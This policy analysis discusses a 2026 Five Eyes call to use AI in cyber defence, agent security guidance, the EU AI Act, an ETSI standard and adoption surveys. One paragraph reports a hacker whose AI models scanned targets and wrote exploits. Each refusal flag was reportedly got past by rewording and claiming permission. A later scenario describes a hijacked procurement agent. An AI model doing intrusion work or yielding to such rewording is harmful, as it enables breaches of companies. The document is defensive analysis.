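Reporters and practitioners immediately noticed that the advice was familiar. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* describes it as "largely the same as it has been for decades" and notes that the agency heads cited no secret sources for their forecast. Vaughan Shanks, who runs the Australian company Cydarm Technologies, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that security teams had been trying to get the basics right for years. He thought they lacked resources rather than urgency, and he wanted government to set targets through laws such as Australia's critical infrastructure legislation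 and let companies work out how to meet them. Cydarm sells incident response products and would benefit from bigger security budgets, but his objection is still strong, because another list won't help a security team that already knows what to do and can't pay for it.

The agency heads had a partial answer, since they addressed the statement to the people who control budgets and asked them to give security leaders "authority and resources". But an appeal to a board is weaker than the legal targets Shanks had in mind.

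Other commentators defended basic security measures. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, told Information Age that companies that put off "foundational hygiene", hoping AI would fix everything, were heading for fast and expensive breaches. He also warned against adding AI tools mainly to save money or time without testing them against attack. Martyn Beal of the security vendor TrendAI called the advice "refreshingly practical" (Tarre, 2026, *Five Eyes AI cyber warning prompts calls for faster defence*). He added four principles of his own for AI security, the first of which was visibility into how a company uses AI.

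Gary Barlet is the public-sector technology chief at Illumio, which sells software to stop intruders from moving through a network. He said too many organisations still think they can "patch their way out of this problem", when they could not keep up with this basic task even before AI. He wanted them to treat a breach as inevitable.

Barlet is right that patching doesn't protect against flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and the agency heads expect AI to uncover more of them. But they agree with him more than his tone suggests. Patching is one of their five steps, and they also advise isolating systems and say outright that breaches will occur. Barlet differs in emphasis, and his emphasis favours the kind of product Illumio sells.

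Most of the vendors' comments follow the same pattern. Gareth Cox of Horizon3.ai told Tarre that the real problem was finding out which weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and recommended continuous automated attack tests. Andy Ward of Absolute Security called for "AI-powered cyber resilience strategies" in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026). They may still be right, but their agreement that the threat is urgent adds little to the evidence for it.

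Better evidence comes from Tom Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). Uren, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes a newsletter on cyber security policy that carries sponsored interviews. He agreed with the agencies that nobody can now confine dangerous hacking skills to well-meaning users. By June 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were close enough to the leading commercial ones to help skilled attackers considerably, though they could not run a whole campaign unaided.

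Uren's main example was a hacker of doubtful skill who used two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS Research, which obtained his files, found that he often typed only vague requests and let Claude work out the rest. The model looked for services exposed to the internet, identified likely flaws and wrote the code to exploit them. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage rules and Opus flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and insisted he had permission. Uren concluded that governments should spend less effort restricting models and more hardening the systems that attackers target.

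The case also supports the old advice. A hacker who starts by searching for exposed services has less to find at a company that has taken the first step on the agencies' list. AI made the hacker in this case faster and more capable, but he still needed a way in. The five steps' familiarity is therefore a poor argument against them. Shanks's criticism that the agencies offered no new means of getting companies to take the steps remains unanswered.

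### May's caution and June's urgency

In June the agency heads told companies to use AI to defend themselves, a month and a half after their agencies had advised keeping agents away from sensitive tasks. Security work is among the most sensitive work a company does. Using an AI tool that reads logs and alerts a person can be consistent with both documents. Using an agent that installs patches by itself is harder to reconcile with the May guidance, which uses such an agent as a cautionary example. When Information Age asked how Australian companies should approach adopting AI, a spokesperson for the Australian Signals Directorate referred the magazine to existing advice.

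### Political criticism

Some critics objected more to the governments behind the advice than to the advice itself. In *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, a report for the political magazine The American Conservative, Berger (2026) quotes the Financial Times's view that the statement amounted to "an arms race between targets and adversaries" and did not make clear what Western governments were doing themselves. The statement was indeed unclear about this, but governments were acting. CISA had issued its directive on security flaws only 12 days earlier.

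Berger also mentions civil libertarians' long-standing warning that governments could use AI security tools against journalists and dissidents. The warning does not apply directly to the agency heads' advice, which is about companies' own defences, but it still has some force because most of the agency heads work for intelligence services.

Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the US House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that the warning underlined how close China was to matching American AI. The warning itself doesn't name China or any other adversary.

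In Australia, the journalist Paul Gregoire found it convenient that the alliance had chosen AI as the solution to the problems AI creates. His article, *Five Eyes Alliance Declares AI Is the Best Way*, appeared on the website of Sydney Criminal Lawyers, a criminal defence firm with no evident stake in security products. More seriously, he argued that countries that build their defences on American models risk losing access to them. In early June 2026, the Australian government and a few companies gained access to a preview of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability made by the American company Anthropic. About a week later, after an order from the White House, Anthropic withdrew the newer Mythos 5 from partners outside the United States.

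The episode supports his argument, since one signatory's government had cut off the others' access to a leading defensive tool ten days before they all signed a call to use AI in defence. It is less clear how much Australia lost. In May its Department of Home Affairs had told government bodies that they did not need the most advanced models for effective defence and should fix neglected fundamentals first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Defenders can also use open-weight models, and Uren says researchers are getting better at finding flaws with them. No government can withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded, though one of the models he discusses, Kimi, comes from China.

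## Overlap with NIST and EU rules, and the evidence of adoption

A company that lets an AI agent spend its money may have to consult the joint guidance, the NIST AI RMF and the EU AI Act. A scenario in the agent guidance, by ASD's ACSC and its co-authors, shows how differently the three would treat the same mistake. In it, a company's agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To save trouble, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and checks those permissions only when the agent first goes live. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

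### The procurement agent under three texts

The agencies recommend a remedy for each of the company's mistakes. Under least privilege, the agent might read contracts but not rewrite them. A central service would check the agent's identity and permissions at every request, and the most powerful actions would need fresh credentials. This check is of little use without least privilege, because a hijacked agent with broad permissions would pass it. A person would also approve high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators decide which actions those are, so the agent cannot exempt itself.

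The NIST AI RMF leaves the choice of controls to the company. Under "govern", the company decides who answers for the agent and sets a policy on software from other suppliers. Under "map", it writes down what the agent is for, which components it relies on and whom it could harm. "Measure" includes testing the agent's security and watching how it behaves in use. Under "manage", the company decides which risks to treat first and keeps a way to switch the agent off. A careful team would probably notice the excessive access while mapping, but it could judge the risk acceptable, leave the access as it was and still follow the framework.

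Three articles of the EU AI Act cover the same matters for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system. Article 15 requires the system to withstand outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change how it behaves. These duties are binding but looser than the agencies' advice. In the scenario, the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action, and being able to stop the system helps only if someone sees a reason to do so.

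The procurement agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, or if its use is listed in an annex to the Act. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. The list mostly covers decisions that affect people's rights, safety or prospects, and it does not include ordinary purchasing. The agent could count as high-risk if it also judged the creditworthiness of individuals.

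Under other parts of the Act, suppliers' staff may have a right to know that they are writing to a machine, and the makers of the most capable models must protect those models against attack. Neither duty limits what the agent can do with the company's bank account. Other EU laws, such as the NIS2 directive on network security, may require the company to manage the risk in general terms. Still, the voluntary guidance covers this agent, which the AI Act's security articles leave out.

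### The delay to the high-risk duties

Even a company with a high-risk agent does not have to meet these articles yet. They were set to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the final regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

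Compliance advice that gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties is therefore out of date. A company that uses an agent to sort job applications has until December 2027 to comply with the Act's requirements on logs, oversight and security, but the agencies' advice on all three has been available since May 2026. The delay did not extend to the whole Act. The Slovenian regulator AKOS reports in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the same regulation added bans, in force from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

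### Who does the matching

No official table matching the agent guidance to the NIST AI RMF or the EU AI Act has been found. The 2023 Guidelines follow the SSDF closely, but in the agent guidance ASD's ACSC and its co-authors only list the AI RMF among further resources and do not match their recommendations to it or to the EU AI Act. They advise companies to "harmonise" their controls for agents with existing frameworks, national guidance and allied agreements. This leaves companies a lot of work, since there are more than 100 recommendations to match. The agencies try to limit that work by telling companies to manage AI security within the frameworks they already use, not as a separate discipline.

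Some respondents complained about duplication when Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a draft code of practice for AI security in 2024. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), some found the number of government cyber security codes confusing, and some could not tell how this one fitted with other official publications. Those who opposed the plan often objected that another standard was unnecessary.

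DSIT replied that its codes are modular, so a company can pick the ones that suit its business and technology, and that officials were working on a consistent message. It also argued that the code brings together requirements from many existing frameworks. But some security companies interviewed later for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) were still unsure whether the codes contained anything new or just summarised older guidance. Others said international standards would take precedence where they had customers overseas.

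### Contributors and self-citation

The list of companies that helped write the 2023 Guidelines, including Google and Microsoft, is the weakest evidence that anyone has adopted the joint guidance. These companies may well follow much of the advice, but contributing to a draft does not show how a company trains or protects its models two years later.

The agencies' references to their own work are not evidence of adoption outside the agencies either. The agent guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners lists the 2023 Guidelines, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* and *AI Data Security* as further reading, which is useful to readers but shows only that the agencies still stand by the older texts.

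### From the 2023 Guidelines to a European standard

Other bodies have built on the 2023 Guidelines, which is better evidence of adoption. The British government drew on them for its draft code, and 123 people and organisations responded to the consultation. DSIT proposed to publish a voluntary code first and then turn it into a global standard. Of the 116 who answered the question about this plan, 80 per cent agreed and 11 per cent did not. Each of the 12 draft principles had support from 83 to 90 per cent of those who answered. People who respond to such consultations usually care about the subject already, so these figures do not show what companies in general think.

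Respondents were less happy with the level of detail. Only 45 per cent thought the code specific enough to improve security, while 32 per cent did not and the rest were unsure. DSIT called the 45 per cent "a majority", though it was only a plurality. It still acted on the complaint by commissioning an implementation guide from the technology company Kainos. Some respondents wanted the government to make the requirements binding at once, but DSIT declined, citing support for its own plan.

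DSIT published the final code in January 2025, with a thirteenth principle on disposing of old models and data. DSIT and the NCSC then took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which issued a technical specification in April and adopted a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), the standard builds on two documents, the 2023 Guidelines and the British code.

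ETSI's standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists related publications under most of its 13 principles. The 2023 Guidelines appear under seven. Only the AI Exchange, from the security group OWASP, appears more often. The NIST AI RMF appears only under the first principle, on staff awareness. A listing does not prove that ETSI took a rule from the source.

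The connection is clearer in the advice on hashes. The British draft adopted the agencies' 2023 recommendation on hashes of model files, and after the consultation DSIT changed "should" to "shall", the word that marks a requirement in a standard. Under EN 304 223, developers "shall release cryptographic hashes" for model components they make available to others, and anyone who claims to meet the standard must do this.

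ETSI also improved on the vague advice about modelling threats. Developers and operators must analyse the threats to their systems. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that this analysis cover specific attacks, including data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive training data from a model's outputs. Operators may also consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls.

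The standard would have helped the company with the procurement agent because it limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those the system needs to function. It is weaker on human approval, since developers should make oversight possible but the standard doesn't require a person to approve a large payment.

ETSI has also written a companion specification for assessing whether a system conforms, which the 2023 Guidelines lacked. National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies don't have to follow the standard unless a law or contract requires it. Britain is the only one of the five countries behind the joint guidance that belongs to the European standards system.

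### Binding rules

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 and the leaders' statement both call for faster patching, for similar reasons. *BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react". The directive came out before the statement, so it cannot have been a response to it, and CISA presents it as an update of two of its own earlier directives. The agreement between the two texts does not show that joint guidance led to the directive.

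The directive is also more practical, since it lets agencies put off fixing low-risk flaws to make time for dangerous ones. CyberScoop reports that agencies had 60 days to revise their procedures for common flaws and 180 days to meet the new timetable. Although the directive does not apply to an American company, a company that wants to follow the leaders' statement would learn more about how to do so from the directive than from the statement.

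The British government kept its AI security code voluntary, but in January 2025 DSIT repeated a commitment to place binding requirements on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI systems. It gave no date, and it planned to build these requirements on voluntary commitments from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul, not on the joint guidance.

### What companies do

No available survey of company practice measures how many companies use the joint guidance, though such surveys should provide the strongest evidence of adoption. The best ones are British, and all finished their fieldwork before the agent guidance came out.

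Interviews for DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) began in January 2024, six weeks after the agencies released the 2023 Guidelines. Of 239 businesses that used AI, 40 per cent said they had security practices specifically for it, 47 per cent had none and 13 per cent did not know. The 40 per cent may be too high, because among businesses that had or planned such practices, 29 per cent could not say what they were. The most common answer, from 27 per cent, was "firewalls for AI". The sample overrepresented large and medium-sized firms, and DSIT warns that it is not representative.

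The same survey undermines the hope that customers would reward suppliers for following the 2023 Guidelines. Asked which security features they expected AI companies to build into their products, 39 per cent of all 350 businesses said none in particular and 33 per cent were unsure, which makes it hard for suppliers to compete on security.

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is more representative and less encouraging. It found that 31 per cent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24 per cent of this group had practices to manage its risks. This does not mean that practice got worse after 2024, because the group includes firms that had not started using AI and the earlier sample favoured larger ones. Only 1 per cent of businesses named the NCSC as a source of security advice, though many more recognised particular government schemes when prompted.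 Businesses may also get the NCSC's advice second-hand from the consultants they hire, who were the most common source.

Researchers working for DSIT surveyed 50 companies that sell AI security services in Britain between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these companies, 92 per cent knew of the British code and 86 per cent knew of the ETSI standard, although ETSI did not adopt the final version of the standard until two weeks into the survey. Before mentioning the code, interviewers asked which guidelines the companies used when creating or selling services. NCSC guidance was named by 58 per cent, the code by 50 per cent and the standard by 48 per cent.

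These are the best figures for influence so far, but they describe a small group of specialists with a commercial reason to know the rules. "NCSC guidance" also covers far more than the 2023 Guidelines. Fewer of the companies brought the documents up with clients (16 per cent for the code and 14 per cent for the standard). Those that knew the documents expected them to have a moderate influence on their work, with an average score of 6.1 out of 10. Many of the most enthusiastic said the code confirmed what they already did. DSIT also reports that 70 per cent of the companies said greater demand from clients would encourage them to offer more AI security services, and 51 per cent said legislation would.
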